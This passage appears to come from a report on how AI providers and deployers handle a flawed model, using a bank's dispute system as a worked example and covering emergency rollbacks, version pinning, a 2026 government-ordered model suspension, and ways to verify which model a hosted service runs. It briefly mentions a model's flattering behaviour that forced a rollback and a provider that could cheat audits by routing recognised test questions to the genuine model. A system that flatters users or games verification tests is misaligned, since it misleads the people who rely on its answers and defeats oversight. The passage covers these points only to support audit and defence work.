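| The reported kind of request | No wrong dates in 15,000 new date calculations |
| Variants | The same result on problems written by people who have not seen the training examples |
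| No reliance on containment | Both results hold with filters and special instructions switched off |
| Ordinary work | No more refusals or errors on other tasks than before the correction |
| Delivery | The corrected version is running on every access route |

By the same arithmetic as in section 1, finding no errors in 15,000 calculations gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 5,000, so the bank would see at most about one error every five days. Testing 1,500 calculations would cost less, but finding no errors would show only that the rate was below 1 in 500, and the bank might still have up to 2 errors a day, no better than with the filter. If the provider did not know which calls were affected and had to test on ordinary traffic, it would need 3 million calls to get the same assurance that 15,000 date calculations give.

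An outside tester can check the results. For Fable 5, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. The provider should also run the tests on every later version before release. In April 2025, OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for flattery, and OpenAI added one only after the rollback.

If a variant turns up after closure, the provider should reopen the original case. Google's Project Zero similarly adds incomplete software fixes to the original report, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. If each variant started a new case, a provider could make a series of narrow repairs and get another 90 days for each.

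## What help does a deployer need to make an emergency change?

In an emergency, a deployer mainly needs an older version of the model that still works, a corrected version it can test, and the provider's test results. Providers should supply these free to every affected deployer. The deployer has to prepare the rest itself, including a way to switch the model off and a replacement for it.

An *emergency change* is a change to a live system made faster than the deployer's normal testing and approval allow. The provider reasonably wants to replace a flawed model at once, because more disputes go wrong every day. The bank, also reasonably, doesn't want an untested model writing to its customers, because a corrected model can have new faults (section 7).

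### What version pinning does and does not protect

A deployer chooses a model by naming it in each call. A full name refers to one version, while an alias refers to whichever version the provider currently prefers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the alias "opus" selected Claude Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own service but could select a different version elsewhere, according to *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese analysis of changes in Claude's behaviour. To pin Opus 4.8, a developer had to write "claude-opus-4-8".

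Suppose the deadline flaw arrived in a version released on 3 March. A bank using an alias would have received the flaw that day, but a bank pinned to the January version would have avoided it. When the provider releases a correction, the alias becomes the safer choice, because a bank using it gets the correction automatically while a bank pinned to the March version keeps the flaw.

A pinned model can still behave differently from week to week, because the provider can change the filters and serving software around it. Claude Code can also switch to another model when the chosen one is overloaded or unavailable. The bank should therefore record which model produced each answer.

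A pinned version also lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires. Anthropic emails customers who use the model directly, but expects those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Intermediaries may give less notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives 14 days. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would drop six models from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September, although it kept one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for individuals on annual plans. An intermediary can evidently keep an old version available for some customers.

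Whether a provider should override a pin depends on the flaw. If the hosting software is putting one customer's card number in another's letter, the provider should repair the software immediately, because the repair does not alter the model. It should also block the refund string without waiting for each deployer's consent. But it should not override the pin to fix the misread deadlines, because the bank can contain that flaw itself and a forced replacement might break something else. The 90-day limit proposed in section 7 would stop the bank from keeping the flawed version indefinitely.

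### An emergency change, hour by hour

Suppose a notice about the deadline flaw reaches the bank at 9:00 on a Tuesday. As in section 6, the flaw affects only date calculations, which make up about 1,000 of the bank's 200,000 daily calls. About 20 of those 1,000 go wrong.

By 10:00, the manager on duty needs to know whether the bank uses an affected version, which functions calculate dates, and which customers could lose money. The bank can identify the functions and customers itself, but it needs exact version names from the provider to tell whether it is affected. It may also need one of the provider's engineers on call to answer questions the notice does not cover, such as whether a vendor's software uses the same version.

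At 10:30, the bank switches off the riskiest function, which automatically sends letters rejecting claims as too late. The model can keep summarising evidence. The bank needs no outside help to switch off the letters if it has already built the switch. But unless the provider has described the conditions that trigger the flaw, the bank has to hold back every letter.

By 17:00, the bank needs another way to do the date calculations. If staff need three minutes for each one, the day's 1,000 calculations will take 50 hours, a day's work for about seven people. Moving all 200,000 calls to staff would take more than 1,400 people. Ordinary software could calculate the dates, but the bank would first have to write and test it. The bank could also use a *fallback model*, one it has already approved as a substitute. If that is the provider's January version, the provider must still be running it and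 have spare capacity, because many other deployers may move to it the same afternoon.

Returning to an older version can interrupt cases already under way. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Fable 5.1 produces records of its reasoning that earlier models cannot read, and the service drops those records if a deployer sends them to an earlier model. A half-finished dispute might then continue without them. The bank could not easily discover this during an emergency, so the provider should include it in its rollback instructions.

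On Wednesday morning, the provider has a corrected version ready. The bank needs it on a *parallel endpoint*, a separate address that accepts calls while the old version keeps running, so that staff can send the same past disputes to both versions and compare the answers. Testing the new version on 3,000 past calculations costs $30 at one cent a call. If it gets all 3,000 right, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about one wrong date a day.

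With the provider's results, the bank can skip the larger test of 15,000 calculations in section 7. It still has to test what the provider can't, such as whether the model follows the bank's rules and whether the bank's other software can read the letters.

Release notes help staff decide what else to test. Anthropic dropped support for two settings that force the model to use a tool in Fable 5.1, so a system that relied on either setting would get errors and fail as soon as the bank switched it to that model. Good notes also help deployers tell whether a change affects them. When Anthropic made its models harder to copy, it warned that software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation might need adjusting and explained how developers could check theirs.

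At 9:00 on Thursday, a manager approves the corrected version for 5% of date calculations, while staff continue to check the answers. If the answers are right, the bank moves the remaining calculations to the new version on Friday. The provider has to keep the old version available throughout, in case the new one turns out worse. Over the next few weeks, the bank completes any tests it skipped and removes its temporary measures. To do this, it needs the provider's explanation of the cause.

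In this example, the bank sends one or two faulty letters between receiving the notice and stopping the letters. If it had left the model running until Thursday's approval, it would have sent about 40. Once the bank has contained the flaw, it has time for two days of testing, and the provider has much less reason to force a replacement on it.

### What bank regulators expect when a model changes

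Banks have long had procedures for *model risk*, the danger of losing money by relying on a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 US guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, banks generally *validate* a model before first using it, which means checking that it performs as expected and identifying its limitations.

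The guidance allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people concerned, and choose suitable controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Thursday's release to 5% of calculations, with staff checking the answers, would fit that description well.

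However, the guidance does not cover the bank's model. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose controls for these systems under their own risk management practices. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

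The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to work out many of the answers themselves in the meantime. A bank writing its own emergency rule could sensibly copy the passage on urgent need.

The guidance gives banks little leverage over vendors. A bank should validate and monitor what it buys, even though the vendor may withhold code, data and methods. The guidance does not require the vendor to supply test results or keep an old version running, so the bank has to obtain those promises by contract.

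### The sudden loss of two models in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from every customer on 12 June 2026 (section 7) to comply with a US export control order that also covered Mythos 5. It had released both models only three days earlier. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic did not consider any flaw dangerous enough for a recall, but the effect on deployers was the same as an emergency withdrawal over a flaw.

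The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 took effect immediately, so Anthropic could not offer a transition period and customers had no time to prepare. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy made by a service that tracks outages.

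Customers who used the models through intermediaries learned about the loss of access at different times. AWS told customers in a notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions and that they could keep using other models, including Opus 4.8. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in Copilot on the same day and named three Claude models that still worked.

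Netlify, a web-hosting company that also passes customers' calls to AI models, took longer. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify announced at 4:25 a.m. on Saturday, more than seven hours after Anthropic's notice, that calls to Fable 5 were failing. It marked the incident resolved on Monday, although Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

Opus 4.8 was the obvious replacement for Fable 5, but it was not always reliable. IsDown's incident list shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8 73 minutes after the suspension notice. Customers switching from Fable 5 may have overloaded it, although it had also had errors on 8 June, before the suspension. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports another 42 minutes of errors on 17 June. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that errors affected several Claude models at once on 23 June.

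An intermediary can also lose access to several models at once. On 17 June, a faulty configuration change at GitHub made most of Copilot's frontier models unavailable for about 70 minutes (GitHub, *Incident with Copilot Availability*, 2026). A fallback from the same provider is usually the easiest to prepare because it needs fewer changes to the deployer's software. It protects the bank from a flaw in one version, but not from a failure of the whole provider or platform.

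Deployers also had fewer older versions to fall back on. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 15 June as planned, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026). Few customers probably wanted to go back that far. But when a newer model has a dangerous flaw, a provider should postpone retiring any version that deployers might need as a substitute.

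This suspension was a fairly easy test of how deployers cope with suddenly losing a model, because few companies could have moved important work to Fable 5 in three days and most still had whatever they had used the week before. The complaints in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) came mainly from cybersecurity, where companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. Opus 4.8 could keep their software running but presumably could not do all of that work.

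When Fable 5 returned with its stricter safety classifier, customers had reason to test it again, because ordinary monitoring could miss the extra refusals. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a refused request returns the code for a successful reply, not an error, so a deployer that counted only errors would not have noticed the change.

### What deployers have to prepare themselves

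Many banks may not be ready to stop a model, though the best-known figure exaggerates the problem. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, American Banker, June 2026) describes a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks. A *kill switch* is a way to stop a model quickly.

In April 2026, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. The respondents worked at banks of all sizes, and most held senior positions. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, 34% chose kill-switch protocols, and the remaining 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks. The survey did not ask whether banks had a kill-switch protocol.

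A respondent whose bank had an excellent kill switch could still have chosen it as the weakest of four strong areas. If everyone had answered at random, any two of the four answers would together have received about half the votes. The result therefore shows that these two areas worry bankers most, but not that 72% of banks lack anything. Wolters Kluwer (2026) encouraged the stronger reading in its press release by reporting that 34% of respondents said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

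Grant Thornton's *Banks are scaling AI. They aren’t governing it fast enough* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 950 executives, banks were more likely than any other industry to describe their AI controls as untested.

A bank should be able to switch off any one function without disconnecting the whole model. It also has to decide who may use the switch. Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* that a kill switch may be useless if nobody knows who has that authority. The person the bank authorizes needs a deputy for nights and weekends, and permission to act before a committee meets.

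The bank should choose and approve a fallback before it needs one. After the June withdrawal, Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* advised companies to pay for minimum backup options in advance. For important functions, at least one should come from a different provider. If the bank regularly sends 1% of its calls to that model, it will know the connection works. At one cent a call, this costs about $7,300 a year, though writing and testing a second set of instructions for that model would cost much more.

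The bank also needs a set of past disputes with known answers, ready for testing any replacement model. Its monitoring should count refusals and changes of model as well as errors. Staff should rehearse the whole process, perhaps in the joint exercises that UK rules require of designated cloud suppliers.

A small deployer can manage with less help. If it makes 500 calls a day and 0.5% involve dates, the flaw puts only two or three calls a day at risk, and one person can check them. The deployer may not need a second model, but it does need to know which calls to check.

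### Who should pay for the help?

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback | Effect on small deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free help for all affected deployers | The provider bears costs that its own flaw caused | Too few engineers to help everyone at once | Entitled to help, but may wait longest |
| Prices fixed in advance | Both sides can budget | The provider may profit from its own flaw | Know the price but may not be able to afford it |
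| Paid support tiers | Regular fees pay for engineers on call | Help goes to those who pay most, not those in most danger | Mostly rely on public documents |

Some help already depends on the type of customer. When GitHub (2026) announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 from Copilot, it encouraged enterprise customers with questions to contact their account managers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offered every customer the support team's help in moving to another model, but did not promise how quickly that help would come.

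Paid support tiers work badly for small deployers in an emergency. A company making 500 calls a day at one cent each pays $1,825 a year for the model. A support plan at $500 a month would cost more than three times as much, and the company might need it for only one afternoon.

Free personal help for everyone would not work either. If each of 5,000 affected deployers needed two hours with an engineer, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years' work for one person. The provider would have to ration that time or raise its prices to cover it.

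The provider should give every affected deployer release notes, test results and rollback instructions for free, since these cost almost nothing to share once written. The parallel endpoint and temporary access to an older version should also be free, even though they use computing capacity. The provider should refund duplicate test calls too, because it should not earn money from checks that its own flaw made necessary. If the bank ran two versions on all its traffic for three days, the extra calls would cost $6,000.

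The provider should set the price of individual engineering work in advance, but it should reserve some free hours for deployments where the model could do the most harm, whatever their size. DORA already accepts a price set in advance as an alternative to free help for EU financial firms. The provider can charge for faster answers to ordinary questions, but access to a working older version should not depend on a deployer's support plan. For the remaining small deployers, the provider could hold a daily open call until the flaw is fixed, so that one engineer can answer the same question for hundreds of them at once.

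## How can a deployer verify that it runs the affected model?

A deployer of a hosted model can check which version it asked for and cheaply test whether the answers resemble that version's, but it usually cannot prove which version produced a particular answer. A deployer that holds the weights can identify the exact version of an unaltered copy, often within minutes.

If a notice describes the bank as "affected", it could mean that the bank runs the affected version or that some of its letters are wrong. If the bank ran the March version on a day when it calculated no dates, it had the flaw but sent no wrong letters. And one wrong deadline does not prove that the bank runs the March version, because every language model gets some dates wrong. The bank mainly needs good records to find out which model it runs, but it has to test the model and search past traffic to find wrong letters.

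### An ingredients list and an affected status

Software companies keep two kinds of record for this purpose. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists a product's components, including those inside other components. A *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange* (VEX) statement records whether a given vulnerability affects a product. When someone finds a vulnerable component, a company can search its SBOMs for it, then use the VEX statements to rule out products that contain it but are not at risk.

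CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) uses the four statuses listed in section 1. An "affected" statement must recommend an action, and a "not affected" statement must give a reason. VEX covers security vulnerabilities, so misread deadlines fall slightly outside its scope, but its fields suit them well enough.

Someone other than the supplier can write a status statement, so the provider can state the status of the model and the bank can state the status of its own system.

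| Field | Provider's statement about the model | Bank's statement about its dispute system |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Provider's security team | Bank's technology risk team |
| Flaw | Deadline flaw, with a case number | The same case number |
| Product | Version released on 3 March | Dispute system, which uses the 3 March version through a cloud platform |
| Status | Affected | Affected |
| Action | Calculate deadlines in ordinary software, or return to the January version | Automatic rejection letters switched off; staff check all date calculations |
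| First issued | 10 March, 09:00 | 10 March, 11:00 |

Suppose the bank also uses the March version in a tool that only translates customers' letters. The bank could mark that tool "not affected", even though the model inside it is affected. According to CISA, a common use of VEX is to state that a product is not affected even though one of its components is.

CISA lists five standard reasons for declaring a product "not affected", but only some apply to model flaws. "Component not present" applies if the bank still runs the January version. "Vulnerable code not in execute path" applies by analogy to the translation tool, which never calculates a deadline. "Vulnerable code not present" has no clear meaning for a model, because no separate piece of code misreads the dates. A fourth reason, that an attacker cannot control the vulnerable code, is irrelevant here because the error occurs without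 an attacker.

The fifth reason is that the product has built-in protections that completely prevent known attacks and that users cannot switch off. A filter that catches 90% of wrong dates does not qualify. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) uses finer statuses, and one of them, "Affected: Mitigated", would describe the filtered system better.

VEX has no default status, so if the provider's statement does not mention a version, the bank should treat that version's status as unknown rather than safe.

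### What an AI inventory has to record

An ordinary SBOM might list the software package that calls the model but leave out the settings that affect whether the flaw appears. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes adding an AI bill of materials, which records what an AI system consists of and how it ran. The bank's version could look like this.

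| Field | Bank's entry | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Full name of the 3 March version, not an alias | Bank, with confirmation from the provider |
| Access route | Cloud platform, region and technical entry point | Bank |
| Mode | Extended reasoning off | Bank |
| Fine-tuning | None (otherwise the original model and the training date) | Whoever did the training |
| Safety filters | Version numbers of all filters | Provider and platform |
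| System instructions | A copy of the text and the date of each change | Bank, and the platform for anything it adds |
| Tools | Refund tool; no date calculator | Bank |

Deployers can easily overlook a model's mode and access route. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products.

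The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials. It covers the model's version, producer and *lineage* (the models it was made from), the input and output filters, and the tools the system uses. It has no separate element for system instructions, so the bank would have to add one. The group also considered including how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left this out. The bank should record it anyway, because a flaw is more dangerous in a model that can send refunds without a person's approval.

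Hosted services can change too often for a conventional bill of materials. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from other countries, recommends a new SBOM for every software update. It says this could overwhelm the supplier and the customer of a cloud service, and suggests that customers could instead retrieve snapshots through an API. If the bank saved a snapshot every hour, it could look up on 10 March what its supplier had reported running on 5 March.

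CISA also recommends stating whether missing information is unknown or withheld. A provider that withholds the details of a filter can still disclose the filter's version number. The bank could then tell whether its calls went through the old filter or the new one.

### Why a model's name proves little

The name in the bank's settings may be an alias that points to a different version next month (section 8). One model can also have several names. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that the same weights often appeared under a rolling alias, a dated version and a free tier on OpenRouter, a service that passes calls to many providers.

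The model's name also doesn't identify what a company adds around the model, such as system instructions, so a customer who checks only the name would miss changes to them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered system instructions three times in 2025. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

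Different hosts may also run the same model differently. Some use *quantization*, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory and money. Bruckner cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. In Bruckner's own tests, 10 of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model differed from each other more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. Updated weights or openly agreed quantization could explain these differences, so they do not prove deception. But they could mean that a flaw is common on one host and rare on another.

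A model's name may not reveal which model it was built from. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. If the two share weights, a Palmyra customer who searched a notice for "Palmyra" could miss a flaw that came from Qwen. But behaviour is an unreliable guide to a model's origin. One Nvidia model, which documents show came from Llama, behaved more like Qwen models than like any Llama model in the study. Because fine-tuned models can inherit flaws (section 1), a deployer needs a written record of its model's lineage.

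### Signed records and public logs

The simplest evidence is a signed release record. The provider calculates a *hash* of the model's weights file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the file. It puts the hash in a record with the version's name and release date, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

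A valid signature proves that the provider issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may still be inaccurate. CISA notes the same limit for signatures on SBOMs. The bank also cannot compare the hash with the model it uses, because it never receives the weights, so it still has to trust that the provider or the cloud platform loaded the right file.

Signed records would be more useful if whoever runs the model issued a short one with every answer, naming the version and filters used. The signer could still be wrong, but the bank would have a clear statement it could search later and use in a dispute.

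A *public tamper-evident log* makes it harder to alter past records. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value represents the whole log. If someone edits an old entry, the final value no longer matches the one outsiders saved earlier. Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites.

If the provider logs the release of the flawed version on 3 March, it cannot later change the date to 5 March, or give the bank one date and a regulator another, without being detected. This works only if independent organisations keep copies of the final value and compare them. The provider could still log a false entry, but everyone would see the same one. In a log with a million entries, the bank needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to confirm that an entry is there.

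### Testing the model that answers

Statistical tests examine the running service instead of the provider's paperwork. They work because language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 usually chose 47, while Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time. A tester repeats a few such questions and compares the answer counts with those from a trusted copy of the model.

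Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked five multiple-choice questions 50 times each. For each question, they calculated a *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least this large if both services gave answers with the same probabilities. They then combined the five p-values into one score:

*T* = (1/5) × the sum of tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)] over the five questions.

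A very small p-value makes its term very large, so one revealing question can outweigh four uninformative ones. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, *T* is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005. This is below the threshold of 0.05 that Miao and colleagues set, so the test would flag the service.

A test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis, and collecting the trusted answers cost at most $0.96 per model. For each model, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. That average gives little weight to false alarms, because the claimed model was actually running in only one of every 16 scenarios. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged 5% of honest services would still be right 99.7% of the time. If the bank ran such a test every day, and the results were independent, it would have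 a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. It should therefore repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

Bruckner's test was less accurate but covered 165 models. When tuned to reject true claims as often as it accepted false ones, it got 7.3% of each wrong. With about 120 requests instead of the full set, that error rate rose to 10.6%. The test was less reliable when the trusted answers came from a different host, which would matter to a bank that buys through a platform. It also excluded models that always reason before answering, including many of the newest.

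Settings can cause false alarms too. When Miao and colleagues added instructions or changed settings without changing the model, some models failed the test often or every time. The bank should therefore send test questions without its usual instructions and record those instructions separately. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts choose their own settings, usually without documenting them, so a tester who uses a single reference can mistake a legitimate setting for a different model.

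A more sensitive method uses *log probabilities*, numbers that some services return to show how likely each possible next word was. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the single letter "x" and compare the numbers over time. In tests on small open models, this method could detect one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers monitored 189 real services for more than four months and found at least 36 likely changes. If the bank had been running such a monitor since February, it could have determined when the March version arrived without asking anyone.

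But only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The method also cannot identify the cause of a change, which could be new weights, different instructions or just different hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists quantization and distillation as other possible causes.

The bank needs to know whether it has the January version, the March version or the correction, not just whether something changed. If it has trusted answers from each, it can calculate which set best explains its own results. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, 50 requests were enough to pick the right model from 15 candidates 99.9% of the time. Those candidates were different models, though, and a correction made by light retraining might give nearly the same random numbers as the flawed version.

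The same calculation can estimate the share of calls going to each model, which would help while a provider gradually moves traffic to a new version. When half the simulated calls went to a second model, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and by less than 2 points with 2,500.

The provider could make these tests much easier by checking that they can distinguish the affected version from the corrected one, then publishing trusted answers for both. The bank itself could not collect answers from the March version after the provider had withdrawn it.

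A determined provider could cheat any of these tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that it could recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Changing the questions' wording makes this harder. After a notice, though, the problem is more likely to be an honest mistake, such as a platform reporting a correction before it has reached every server. A company making that mistake has no reason to treat test questions differently, so a test has a good chance of catching it.

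### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

An *attestation* is a signed statement about what model or software is running, and either a person or hardware can sign it. For hardware to sign one, the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, and that software hashes the model's weights. The bank sends a new random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The bank then compares the hashes with those in the provider's signed release record.

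The report proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular set of software and weights. It must also be tied to the encrypted connection that carries the bank's calls, or the operator could show the bank a report from one machine and answer its calls from another. The bank has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checked that the approved software loads only the approved weights. It also has to trust that nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip.

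Cloud companies already rent out machines that support attestation, including some with AI chips. But a large model may run on many chips across thousands of servers, and every server that handles the bank's calls would need to support it. The bank cannot add that support itself. The standard terms described in section 3 offer audit reports, not attestations, so the bank would have to negotiate for them. Cai and colleagues, whom Bruckner cites, argue for hardware attestation because simple comparisons of outputs fail under ordinary variation.

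A *cryptographic proof of inference* would remove the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider produces a proof that those weights and the bank's prompt produced that answer. The bank can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the whole calculation. The bank still needs a reliable record linking the commitment to the March version.

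The proof is difficult to produce because it has to account for every arithmetic operation the model performs. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every word fragment performs roughly 200 billion operations per fragment. If each proof took only one minute of machine time, proving the bank's 200,000 daily calls would keep about 139 machines busy around the clock.

Spot checks could reduce the number of proofs needed. Suppose the bank chose 100 calls a day at random for proof, after the provider had answered them. If another model had produced 5% of the answers, the bank would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. But proofs for the largest models are still at the research stage, so a deployer should not plan its emergency response around them.

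Both methods identify the model without showing that it works properly. Even a perfect proof that the March version wrote a letter would not show whether the deadline in it is correct.

| Method | What it proves | Whom the bank must still trust | Cost or error rate | Use with a large hosted model today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed release record | The provider issued the record and nobody altered it | The provider, and whoever loads the model | Very low cost | Ready, if the provider issues records |
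| Public log | Everyone sees the same record, and nobody has rewritten it | The same companies, plus independent monitors | Under 1 kilobyte per check | Ready, if the provider publishes to one |
| Statistical test | The answers resemble those of a known version | Whoever supplied the trusted answers | Up to $0.048 a test in Miao and colleagues' study; 7.3% error in Bruckner's | Ready, and needs no special access |
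| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded the approved software and weights | The chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the software | Suitable chips in every server, and some lost speed | Possible, if the provider and platform offer it |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights produced this answer | Whoever linked the commitment to the version | Far more computation than the answer itself | Research |

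### When the deployer holds the weights

A deployer that runs the weights itself can hash its model files and compare the hash with the one in the notice. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 200-gigabyte model (100 billion parameters at two bytes each) would take just over three minutes. A match identifies the model more certainly than any statistical test could. The deployer should hash the copies on the machines that serve requests, because the copy in its archive may be a different version.

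A mismatch does not prove that the deployer's model is unaffected, because quantization and fine-tuning change the hash without necessarily removing the flaw. If the bank had fine-tuned the March version on its own letters, the new file's hash would match nothing in the notice, but the model could still misread deadlines. The bank would have to find the original model in its lineage record, then mark its own version "under investigation" until it had tested that version.

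Tools can help create those records. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a free generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, that produces AI bills of materials for models on Hugging Face. But much of its input can come from model cards, which developers write themselves. If a developer never recorded which model it started from, the generator may have no base model to list.

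A deployer that rents a hosted copy of a model with public weights cannot hash the host's files, but it can run its own copy and calculate how likely that copy would be to produce the text the host returned. *API-TAIL* uses this approach to look for a host that answers only some calls with a cheaper model. The method needs only ordinary replies from the host, but the deployer needs enough computing power to run the model. The bank cannot do this because its provider keeps the model's weights secret.

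## How can anyone show whether the flaw has appeared in a particular deployment?

A deployer can try to reproduce the flaw in tests, and it can search its records for past cases. Tests measure how often the flaw appears in a given setup, but only a search can identify the customers it affected. Neither can prove that the flaw never appeared, only limit how many cases might remain undiscovered.

Suppose the bank has confirmed that its dispute system ran the March version for the seven days before the notice arrived. The model handled 1.4 million calls that week. About 7,000 involved date calculations, and the model got about 140 of those wrong. Sending the same 7,000 requests again would not show the bank which calculations had been wrong. If every date calculation has a 1-in-50 chance of failing, the second run would also produce about 140 errors, but only about three would be in the disputes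 that went wrong the first time.

### What a clean test result means

If every call has the same chance *p* of failing, the formula in section 1 gives a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ that *n* tests all miss the flaw. If the bank's staff test 3,000 calls that are representative of its ordinary traffic, they have about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The formula also shows how common the flaw could be after a clean result. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a 5% chance, which is very close to 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%, which would mean 200 bad outcomes a day, ten times the real number. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports that statisticians have used such limits since 1934 and cites work from 1993 showing that demonstrating a very small failure rate takes very many trials.

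The bank would need to run 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw (section 1). At one cent a call, the tests would cost $300, but a person who took three minutes to check each answer would need 1,500 hours.

| Tests | Chance of missing the flaw | Upper limit if nothing goes wrong | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ordinary calls | 74% | 200 bad outcomes a day | 150 hours |
| 30,000 ordinary calls | 5% | 20 a day | 1,500 hours |
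| 150 date calculations | 5% | 20 a day | 7.5 hours |
| 3,000 date calculations | Almost zero | 1 a day | 150 hours |

Tests aimed at the triggering conditions work better because they skip calls where the flaw cannot appear. The bank can count its date calculations from its own records, so it only has to test how often those go wrong. The last two limits in the table assume that the flaw affects only date calculations. If the provider has described the conditions too narrowly, even thousands of date tests will not reveal errors elsewhere, so the bank should also test some ordinary calls.

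When nobody knows which conditions produce the flaw, the provider can search for them more efficiently than the bank can. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe one method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. It starts many answers, uses the model's internal signals to estimate which unfinished ones are most likely to end in the failure, and devotes more of the remaining tests to those. They found this more efficient and reliable than plain random sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a deployer of a hosted model does not have.

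A provider that gives the bank an estimated rate should also consider whether the estimate might be too high or too low. If the true rate is 20 a day, an estimate of 40 wastes some staff time, but an estimate of zero could lead the bank to keep sending the letters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

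### Whether the tests resemble the deployment

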